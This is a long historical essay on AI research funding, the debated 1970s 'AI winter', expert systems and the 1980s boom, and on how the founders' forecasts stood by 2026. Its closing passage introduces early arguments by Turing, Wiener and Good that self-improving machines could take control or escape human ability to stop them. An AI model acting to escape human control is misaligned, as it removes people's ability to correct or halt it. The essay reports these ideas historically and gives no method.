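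Newell recalled that researchers told ARPA about their plans only in general terms, and that once the money arrived "we did what we thought was right with it". Contracts lasted several years, which let students finish their doctorates and gave researchers time for risky work, most of which ARPA expected to fail. But Roland and Shiman also point out that a few laboratories took most of the money, so promising groups elsewhere never got a chance, and that the outlook of those few could spread to the whole field. They found hardly any accusations of favouritism, though, even from researchers who got nothing.

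The system also left AI dependent on the goodwill of very few people. Haigh points out that the work was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and produced nothing with enough commercial potential to attract other sponsors. He concludes that the field's health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was imminent. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* interview in which Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, said that researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was hard to get.

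This doesn't explain all the famous forecasts. Simon made his in 1957 and 1960, before IPTO existed, and the grants of the 1960s required so little that nobody had to promise ARPA a machine by a certain year. The system rewarded large, fairly vague visions and gave researchers little reason to correct those that had become too hopeful, which was safe as long as the sponsor did not ask for results.

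### The sponsor asks for results

Congress was the first to change the terms of funding. In November 1969, as opposition to the Vietnam War grew, it passed a defence act with an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that limited the Department of Defense to research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 ARPA became DARPA, with the added D standing for "Defense".

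Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, the year the Lighthill report came out. Roland and Shiman trace it to a statute of 19 November 1969, more than two years before Lighthill finished writing. By their dating, American military sponsors were under pressure to show practical results before anyone could have read his criticisms.

Larry Roberts, who became director of IPTO in 1969, recalled that the amendment meant more paperwork and a larger share of development work. He also said his office wrote its submissions to Congress on AI to emphasise the possible impact of the research rather than the theory. The requirement to show relevance therefore gave officials a new reason to make promises, this time about military uses.

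A project on speech shows how hard it was to judge research by results. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to building a computer that could understand continuous speech, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. After five years, a Carnegie Mellon program called Harpy had at least come close to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had decided in advance exactly how to test the programs, and some DARPA managers considered the project a failure. DARPA cancelled the five-year continuation Roberts had planned. Roland and Shiman say only that speech research missed its benchmarks. In the National Research Council's fuller account, the dispute was partly about the test.

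George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, asked what was new about every proposal, how DARPA would measure its success and what its milestones were. As he remembered it, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions. He compared this to wanting a cashier's booth in the Pentagon. He cut basic AI research and favoured projects such as a simulated Navy command centre.

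In 1974 or 1975, DARPA stopped funding Shakey, the robot that *Life* had written about in 1970, according to Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012). Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), thought that military officials found robots too far off to be useful and a little too scary to support. They wanted systems that would help commanders make decisions. His group turned to a program that would advise an apprentice technician on tasks such as repairing equipment. The program used much of the same planning software, and Nilsson said the group still thought of the work as robotics, with the apprentice's muscles in place of Shakey's motors. A list of cancelled projects therefore exaggerates how much research stopped.

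Lighthill's report had some influence in the United States. The National Research Council says it led the Department of Defense to set up a panel that included several leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. The panel's work informed Heilmeier, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether Lighthill's report caused a wider collapse of funding. Given the order of events, the report probably strengthened a policy that DARPA would have followed anyway.

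### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

In the usual account, there was a first AI winter. Some of the histories that Muehlhauser read date its start to around 1973, when DARPA reduced its AI funding and the British government, relying on Lighthill's report, decided to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Online summaries commonly date it from 1974 to 1980.

Some people who were there remember it differently. In his 2009 history of the field, Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He grants that the Mansfield amendment and the Lighthill report made things difficult for basic research, but says the promise of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, remembered "explosive growth". When he joined the laboratory a few years later, he noticed that the problems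 were starting to look harder.

Haigh denies that there was a winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew about 19% a year before the supposed winter began and 23% a year during it. The ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

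This is good evidence that more people were interested in AI, but weak evidence about funding, because many members were not funded AI researchers. A few years later, SIGART's bulletin described part of the AI community as a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought the subject might be relevant to them. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. But books attacking AI would add to that count too, and several critics published books in those years.

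Haigh is more convincing about how the story of a winter could have spread. The laboratories that depended most on DARPA felt any cuts most, and people from those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, while AI was growing at universities that had never had a large DARPA contract. But if ARPA really outspent the rest of the world and gave most of the money to a few laboratories, a deep cut there would have removed much of the field's funding, even if it affected a minority of the researchers.

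The budget figures for the 1970s don't settle the question because they cover much more than AI. The National Research Council's tables of federal spending on AI start in 1984. The budget figures in this table come from Roland and Shiman, and the membership figures come from Haigh.

| Measure | What happened | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation | Fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and was still below its 1970 level in 1979 | How much of the fall affected computing |
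| IPTO's budget | Stagnant from 1975 to 1977, then $82 million by 1982 | How much went to AI and how much to networks and other work |
| Share of IPTO's budget for basic research | About 60% in the early 1970s and 42% in 1980 | Whether total spending on AI fell |
| Federal funding for mathematics and computer science | Did not regain its 1967 level until 1982 or 1983 | AI's share |
| SIGART membership | Nearly tripled from 1973 to 1978 | Whether the members had any funding |

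The first four rows show a long squeeze on government research that started before 1973, but none shows what happened to AI in particular. The National Research Council addresses this most directly, saying that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", while demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. It gives no figures. Its account could well be compatible with Heilmeier's cuts, because DARPA could have spent about as much on AI as before while moving the money from open-ended research to applications. Researchers used to Newell's kind of freedom would still have felt this as a loss.

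There is therefore a good case that Britain had an AI winter in the 1970s, at least in funding. In the United States, robotics and speech research lost funding and basic research became harder to fund, but there is no good evidence of a general collapse, and interest in the subject clearly grew. The military did not lose faith in AI either. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that the Pentagon's civilian science advisers ranked AI second on a list of technologies in 1981. Haigh is right that the field as a whole had no winter, although his membership figures alone are not enough to show this.

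### Smaller worlds and more knowledge

AI researchers also narrowed their aims in the 1970s, for scientific as well as financial reasons. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, the program Lighthill had admired, for his 1971 thesis at MIT, and the journal *Cognitive Psychology* gave a whole issue to it the next year. SHRDLU's microworld was a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a robot arm.

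SHRDLU worked out a sentence's grammar and meaning together. The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid already on a block or to a block already in the box. A person would look at the table to see which, and SHRDLU could check its model of the table. Each verb was a small program, so obeying a command meant running the right program on the right objects. SHRDLU could also work out what "it" referred to, point out ambiguous questions and answer questions about its own actions.

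Outside a microworld there is no complete list of facts to consult, and verbs can have several meanings. For example, people can pick up a block, a language, a passenger or a bad habit. Researchers had hoped that SHRDLU's techniques would lead to programs that understood language in general, but the techniques did not. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a later column in the same magazine, Haigh reports that Winograd came to criticize his own program, saying that he had carefully scripted its famous conversation and that the program was never reliable, even about blocks. Winograd left AI to study software design.

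Many researchers concluded that programs needed more knowledge, and that better methods of reasoning would not make up for the lack of it. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich called this one of the "few hard and fast results" of AI's first twenty years. Bar-Hillel had reached the same conclusion about translation in 1960. From 1974 Minsky developed frames as one way to store such knowledge. A frame describes a typical object or event and fills in the details that people usually take for granted. A frame for a birthday party might include guests, presents and a cake, which the program would assume were there unless it learned otherwise. A more specific frame, such as one for a child's party, could inherit most of its contents from the general one. Somebody still had to write the frames, but they partly answered Bar-Hillel's point that people infer most facts when they need them.

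Expert systems reduced that work by each covering one narrow field, to which they applied rules collected from human specialists. Dendral, the chemistry program that Lighthill had praised, was an early one and took almost ten years to develop. Mycin, which Stanford researchers built between 1972 and 1980 to diagnose blood infections, kept its medical rules separate from the part of the program that applied them. The researchers could therefore remove the rules and offer the rest, under the name Emycin, as a shell for other subjects. The General Problem Solver was divided in a similar way, but its makers had been most interested in the general core, whereas most of the value of an expert system was in its rules.

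Collecting the rules became a job called "knowledge engineering". The engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote some rules and ran them on test cases. When the system got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the mistake and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's and the leading promoter of expert systems, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

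Definitions of the field left room for these smaller aims. The National Research Council uses Avron Barr and Feigenbaum's 1981 definition of AI as the part of computer science that designs systems with characteristics people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and reasoning. A program that did one of these things in one field would qualify. According to Haigh, the textbooks of the time mostly described specialised systems in detail, though few of these had been used on more than a chosen demonstration. They also left out neural networks, which Rich dismissed in two sentences.

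Doug Lenat kept the larger aim. In his Cyc project, which began in 1983, people would write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn everything else by reading. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. The plan was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. Cyc now has about 30 million rules, but it has not fulfilled Lenat's original vision, partly because it proved impossible to make so much knowledge consistent.

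### The boom of the 1980s

Expert systems finally gave AI a product to sell. The best-known example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers ordered computers with many parts, and XCON turned each order into a full specification for the factory. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

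Keeping such systems up to date was expensive. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. That was probably still worthwhile, since 59 people at $200,000 each would have cost less than $12 million. Other companies had less to gain. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont had a hundred expert systems and saved about $10 million a year. That is about $100,000 per system, half of what one specialist would have cost at the same rate. McCarthy complained that expert systems were brittle, meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could make them useless. Companies that had bought them to rely less on scarce experts had to hire other scarce experts to maintain them.

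At first few buyers worried about this, and governments also invested in AI. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum campaigned for a similar national effort in the United States, warning that Japan might overtake American computing as it had American television and motorcycle manufacturing. Britain's Alvey programme restored the AI funding the government had cut after Lighthill's report. The same textbook estimates that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

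DARPA responded to Japan by launching Strategic Computing in 1983, a programme it expected to cost $1 billion over ten years. The agency promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share for applied research rose from 58% to 69%. Despite this increase, funding remained more formal than in the 1960s. The Good Science Project describes new rules that required agencies to advertise any contract above $10,000 and wait for bids, so a manager could no longer simply call a researcher and arrange a grant.

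Some researchers thought the boom would end badly. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation would make no progress, every startup would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI. He said some people called this the "AI winter", a play on "nuclear winter", the idea that soot from a nuclear war could cool the planet. McDermott did not claim to have coined the phrase, but the panel helped popularize it. He used it to warn about the future, and people applied it to the 1970s only in retrospect.

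Much of what he described happened. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its computing research towards fast numerical calculation. The market for expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, collapsed when ordinary workstations became good enough. Many expert system companies also failed.

DARPA's own accounts show that Strategic Computing spent almost exactly $1 billion, though some of that went to chips and new kinds of computers. Roland and Shiman suspect the programme was always a "triumph of packaging over substance", because nobody gets a billion dollars in new money from Congress without promising a lot. Still, they think it probably spent the money at least as well as most government research. Speech recognition made good progress, and the work on vehicles laid foundations for later self-driving cars.

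The term "AI winter" fits this slump much better than it fits the 1970s, because both money and interest fell. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak in the 1980s. Haigh thinks the slump lasted two decades, although he notes that funding and publications in South Korea kept rising at first. AI methods also remained in use inside other products. The United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, partly because the patent rules changed.

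### What happened to the forecasts

The excitement of the 1980s did not bring back the founders' forecasts. Muehlhauser concludes that it was mostly about useful programs for narrow tasks. Even the 1982 *Fortune* article, which began by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, warned readers about the first-step fallacy. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three predictions of human-level AI by individuals from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men based their dates on when computing power would match their estimates for the brain if it kept growing at the same pace, so the dates had little to do with expert systems.

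Muehlhauser acknowledges that the collection is not a fair sample. Its compilers had links to a particular group of futurists, and a search through other circles might have found other forecasts. Researchers who published no dates had not necessarily given up on the goal. In Michie's 1972 survey, most respondents still expected the field to reach it within fifty years. The histories suggest that older researchers had learned from the 1960s to be careful about what they said in public, and that some warned younger colleagues to do the same. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey of experts on the question until 2005, so there is little evidence of what researchers in the 1980s privately expected.

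## How the goals stand in 2026

All the founders' deadlines have passed. Machines have reached several of the goals, each time later than forecast and usually by learning from examples, an approach most of the field had set aside by 1970. Other goals are still open, and a few are worded so loosely that people can reasonably disagree about whether machines have met them.

| Goal | Deadline | Met | Delay | Method |
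|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years | Search, as expected, but with more speed and less judgement |
| Important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts as important | 29 or 59 years | Symbolic search in 1996, neural networks with a symbolic proof checker in 2026 |
| Music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed date | Unclear | Recombining existing music or learning from it |
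| Most psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Not met | 59 years so far | – |
| Turing's five-minute game | About 2000 | 2025, or 2014 on a lenient reading | 25 or 14 years | Neural networks trained on text |
| Any work a man can do | 1980 | Not met | 46 years so far | Neural networks, for the parts machines can do |
| Few areas of intellect beyond machines | 1992 to 1997 | Arguably by 2026 | About 30 years | Neural networks |
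| Dartmouth aims of language and abstraction | None | Largely, in the 2020s | – | Neural networks |

### Chess

Of the 1950s goals, chess came closest to going as planned. Deep Blue searched ahead from the current position, as Simon and Newell had expected. But they had wanted a program that looked at a few well-chosen moves, as they thought people did, whereas Deep Blue depended on 480 chips built only for chess. It therefore did little to fulfil the hope that chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy remarked that chess programs don't know they are chess programs and can represent mainly particular positions.

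AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, came closer to the selective search Simon and Newell had in mind, although it learned which moves to consider instead of using rules of thumb written by people. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network picked out the moves worth considering, which let it beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. The same method worked for go and shogi (Japanese chess).

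### An important new theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove that four colours are enough for any map. The computer worked through nearly 2,000 cases, but people had devised the proof, so this was at most half of what Simon and Newell had predicted. A better candidate came in 1996, when a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from the 1930s, was that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The program found the proof itself after searching for about eight days. Most mathematicians had never needed the result, but if it counts as important, the prediction came true 29 years late, by a method that Simon and Newell would have recognised.

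On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, produced by a model it had not made public. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the release contained full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. One result is that no algorithm can decide, for every equation made from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions.

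The model also failed often. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had given it 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. That rate is low, but specialists had tried and failed to solve these problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired fourteen others.

On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle to face every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

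In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes the problem in terms of how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after T looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the string. The conjecture was that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value, however many bits there are.

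Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes how an ordinary computer can use this. The computer reads the most influential bit, which leaves a simpler polynomial, and repeats until no remaining bit matters much. The polynomial is then nearly constant, so it gives the quantum computer's likely answer. The number of bits read grows only as a fixed power of T. Quantum computers therefore have no exponential advantage in number of looks on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. They keep their advantage on inputs with a hidden pattern, such as those in the best-known quantum method for factoring large numbers.

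PSI's system, running a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic, completed a proof on the third day, building on ideas from several mathematicians. Aaronson thought people would very probably have found one given some more years. In September 2025, he had reported that a language model supplied a key step in one of his papers, but he thought it almost certainly could not write a whole paper that was correct and good.

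### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It says that all the points in the vertical strip between 0 and 1 where the zeta function equals zero lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. The positions of these points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

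One of OpenAI's October papers had already shown that none of these points lie above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. According to Leech and colleagues, this means that the number of primes below any number x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers this to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, that reduces the possible error from around 10¹⁴ to around 10⁸.

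Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had checked four things:

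1. The Riemann hypothesis had the correct statement in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people could compile Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them came with their own proofs that they could not accept a false one.

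Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The OpenAI and PSI results fit Simon and Newell's prediction better than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these theorems, because people mainly chose the problems and built the systems. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose two ideas to combine and found a promising setting for them, and Claude then outpaced him. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) calls an AI-assisted proof a new kind of intellectual achievement, but cannot tell how much of Alpöge's success came from his skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing.

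Simon and Newell also expected the computer to discover the theorem it proved. Most of the 2026 theorems were conjectures stated long before. One exception, where the machine found the answer as well as the proof, concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The number of steps grows as n raised to some power, which is 3 for the method taught in schools. Mathematicians had been lowering the power since the late 1960s, and many felt sure the best possible value was 2. OpenAI's models proved in October that 9/4 is achievable and in late November that nothing lower is. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had doubted the answer was 2, but had not expected a proof of any value above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

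Newell and Simon would have recognised only part of the method. Lean belongs to the same tradition as *Principia Mathematica*, in which every proof breaks down into small steps that follow fixed rules. But trained neural networks now find the steps, and they don't give the kind of insight into problem-solving that Newell and Simon wanted from the Logic Theorist. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. OpenAI calls its later manuscripts "raw research data". By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft of a readable account of the Riemann proof, but the draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

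### Music and psychology

The music prediction is met only if critics accept a computer's work as having considerable aesthetic value. It is weaker evidence that listeners can't tell the work from a human's. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard a piece by Bach and two in his style, one by a music professor and one by a program that the composer David Cope had written to recombine patterns from existing scores. The audience took the program's piece for the real Bach and the professor's for the computer's.

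That shows that a program could write convincing music in Bach's style thirty years after the deadline, but Bach had already invented the style. Programs trained on recordings now produce finished songs in almost any popular style, and some have drawn large audiences, though popularity doesn't show that critics admire them. Critics may mark a piece down if they know that it came from a computer, and if they don't know, they may be judging a skilful copy. The prediction came true by the 1990s if skilful copies count, but anyone who requires an original work that critics admire as they admire a major composer's can reasonably say that it hasn't.

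The psychology prediction has partly come true. From the 1960s psychologists increasingly described the mind in the language of computing, with memory stores, limited capacity and stages of processing. Simon and Newell's prediction allowed for "qualitative statements" about programs, and many theories of memory and attention fit that description. Others have run as programs, including Soar, which Newell helped to create in the 1980s. But the prediction was about most theories in psychology, and most theories of personality, emotion, development and social behaviour are still verbal. As late as 2021, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued that psychologists should write computational models much more often, because doing so would expose gaps that are easy to miss in verbal theories.

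Programs that now predict behaviour well may still not be theories in Simon and Newell's sense. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did in nearly every experiment. The General Problem Solver predicted much less, but anyone could read its rules and check whether people followed them. Psychologists can't read an explanation from Centaur's billions of adjustable weights and test it in the same way.

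### Turing's game

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, describes the closest modern version of Turing's game. They recruited 284 people, some of them students and the rest paid online participants. In each of about a thousand games, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a computer program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The programs were the language models GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 and the older GPT-4o, along with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

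Some versions of the models had detailed instructions to play a young, introverted person who used slang and knew internet culture. The others had only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human.

| Program | Interrogator chose the program as the human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% | 44% |
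| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | 79% |

With the first four programs, interrogators made the right identification less often than Turing's 70% limit. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human much more often than they picked the actual human, which is far more than Turing asked for. The result came 25 years after the date he gave. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which people talked to one partner at a time, they judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations and real humans in 67%.

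The program Eugene Goostman had arguably met the forecast in 2014, when it convinced 33% of the judges at an event in London. It played a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and its ignorance. This is a good reason not to give it much credit, but the 2025 result has a similar problem. GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when it played a character, although the character made it no more intelligent. Many interrogators relied on small talk and paid attention to tone and personality.

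The test therefore measures how well a machine imitates a person, which depends only partly on intelligence. Turing anticipated this, since he expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The objection doesn't affect his forecast, which was about success in the game, but it limits what success proves about human-level AI. A harder test would give skilled interrogators more time. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass such a test, with two-hour interviews, by 2029.

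Turing's method has held up better than his estimate of the storage it would need. Developers now train language models on text and then reward good answers, much as he proposed to educate his child machine. But 10⁹ binary digits were not enough. The version of Llama in the experiment has 405 billion weights, which take up about 6,500 times as much space at the usual 16 binary digits each.

Turing's other forecast, that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, has partly come true. OpenAI reports how many hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking" its theorems took, without explaining the word "thinking". Many philosophers and scientists would still contradict anyone who said that machines literally think.

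### Translation and the Dartmouth aims

Dostert hoped in 1954 that about a hundred rules might be enough to translate scientific writing. Today's translation systems learn from enormous amounts of text instead of using such a list, and they translate ordinary prose between major languages well enough that researchers have trouble testing them. Tom Kocmi and colleagues, who run the main annual comparison of translation systems, subtitled their 2025 report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. Quality is lower in languages with little text to learn from, and people still check translations where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as contracts. Bar-Hillel's partnership between human and machine continues in that work, though the machine does nearly all of it.

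Machines now use language well enough to meet any standard the Dartmouth group had in 1955. The group also wanted machines to form abstractions and concepts, and the 2026 proofs are good evidence that they can. Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's model proved it in the October release. The proof used what Moshkovitz, in messages that Aaronson quotes, called a "completely new bizarre code", rather than either of the two that specialists would have expected. She found the paper horribly written, but the proof surprised her in a way that a rearrangement of familiar ideas would not have.

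Machines have also contributed to the theory of complexity sought in the proposal. The October announcement of the local smoothing proof included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that any method for solving satisfiability takes exponential time in the hardest cases. The combinatorial explosion is therefore less severe in theory than most experts had thought, but nobody has settled whether P equals NP.

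Even the proposal's most speculative item, on randomness and creativity, has a counterpart in language models. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one partly at random. This is close to the randomness guided by intuition that the proposal called attractive.

The Dartmouth conjecture is harder to judge. Machines can now simulate many features of intelligence, as the Dartmouth researchers hoped. But the researchers expected to describe those features precisely first, and nobody has written a precise description of how to translate a sentence or choose a promising line of proof. Developers instead described a learning procedure, which produced these abilities. One could call the trained network's weights a precise description, since a computer can follow them exactly, but people mostly can't read them.

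### Any work a man can do

Simon's 1960 forecast is still open. Machines have progressed furthest in software. The Riemann proof is itself a working program of 17 million lines, and Rubinstein used an AI coding tool to run his check of it. Lean code suits machines well because the computer immediately rejects any faulty step, so a model can try again until it succeeds. Ordinary software gives weaker feedback because its tests may miss mistakes, and most office work gives even less.

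Two studies from the autumn of 2025 show that how well AI does professional work depends heavily on the task. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing an engineering plan, and asked experienced professionals to compare the work of models and people without knowing which was which. The professionals rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as designing a product or making an animated video. The best agent produced work that a client would have accepted in 2.5% of the projects.

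Both figures are more than a year old and understate what current models can do, but the difference between them is still informative. A GDPval task comes with the relevant documents and a clear request, much like a microworld, while a freelance project can involve many kinds of file, and one serious error anywhere can spoil it.

Progress on physical work has been slower, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless even though they are extremely complex. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and in his account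 it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

Simon's 1960 exception for physical work in rough places looks similar, but he was writing about relative cost, whereas Moravec was writing about what was difficult to build at all. The order in which Simon expected machines to take over has held up much better than his date. His own example is weaker, since driverless trucks have hauled ore in Australian mines since about 2008. Mines are rough, but they are also private, carefully mapped and almost free of pedestrians. Driverless taxis now handle city streets, which are much less orderly. People still do almost all plumbing, nursing and building repairs, which require handling unfamiliar objects in places that nobody has prepared.

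The paradox is a useful rule of thumb rather than a law. It highlights the tasks where people and machines differ most and leaves out the many that are easy or hard for both. It also did not predict that machines would learn everyday facts from text, such as the size of toy boxes, while household robots lagged behind. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that developers could collect trillions of written words but had no comparable record of what hands feel and do. If so, the gap could narrow once robots gather enough experience.

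Minsky's 1967 forecast is easier to defend than Simon's because it covered only the intellect. Machines now probably do some work that an expert would respect in all but a few intellectual fields. Whether this makes the problem of artificial intelligence "substantially solved" depends on how much weight one gives the freelance projects, which require a machine to manage a long job as well as do its parts.

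### Two anniversaries

In July 2006, McCarthy, Minsky, Ray Solomonoff, Oliver Selfridge and Trenchard More, who had all taken part in the 1956 workshop, returned to Dartmouth for a fiftieth-anniversary conference. None of them thought the goal had been reached. McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that year that a breakthrough would still take new ideas, and he saw no "well accepted plausible plan" for human-level AI. At the conference he called human-level AI likely but not assured by 2056. Selfridge expected machines to fall short even then, and More thought they were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Solomonoff disagreed with both. He said that really smart machines were not far off and that the danger was political.

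Kurzweil told the same audience to expect a machine that could pass the Turing test within 25 years. Many of them disagreed, but Jones and Bergen published their result 19 years later. Two other speakers discussed the approach that would produce that result. Simon Osindero, who worked with the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, spoke about more powerful networks, and Peter Norvig of Google described an Arabic-English translation system built by a team in which nobody spoke Arabic. McCarthy still preferred logic, though he thought it silly to propose abandoning either the engineering approach or the imitation of the nervous system.

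Dartmouth marked the seventieth anniversary of the 1956 meeting with a conference in October 2026. According to its *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference* page, the first meeting was about how machines could think, and the new one was about where AI should never replace human judgement and who is accountable when it fails. Nobody needed to ask the new questions in 1956, when the best program could prove a few dozen theorems that were already in a book. The Rockefeller Foundation paid part of the cost of both meetings.

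The mathematician David Mumford argued at the 2006 conference that probability was gradually displacing brittle logic in AI, and the language models of 2026 support his view. But according to Dartmouth's *Signature Events*, he returned to Dartmouth in September 2026 to lecture on what such models might still lack before they can act with agency.

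## Early arguments about machines that improve themselves and escape control

Some of the people who expected intelligent machines also asked what would happen after someone built one. The Dartmouth proposal mentioned self-improvement but no danger. Turing thought machines would eventually take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people might not be able to stop a machine in time. I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines, which would far surpass human intelligence. They made these arguments between 1951 and 1965, when the best programs played checkers and proved short theorems, so there was very little evidence to test the arguments against.

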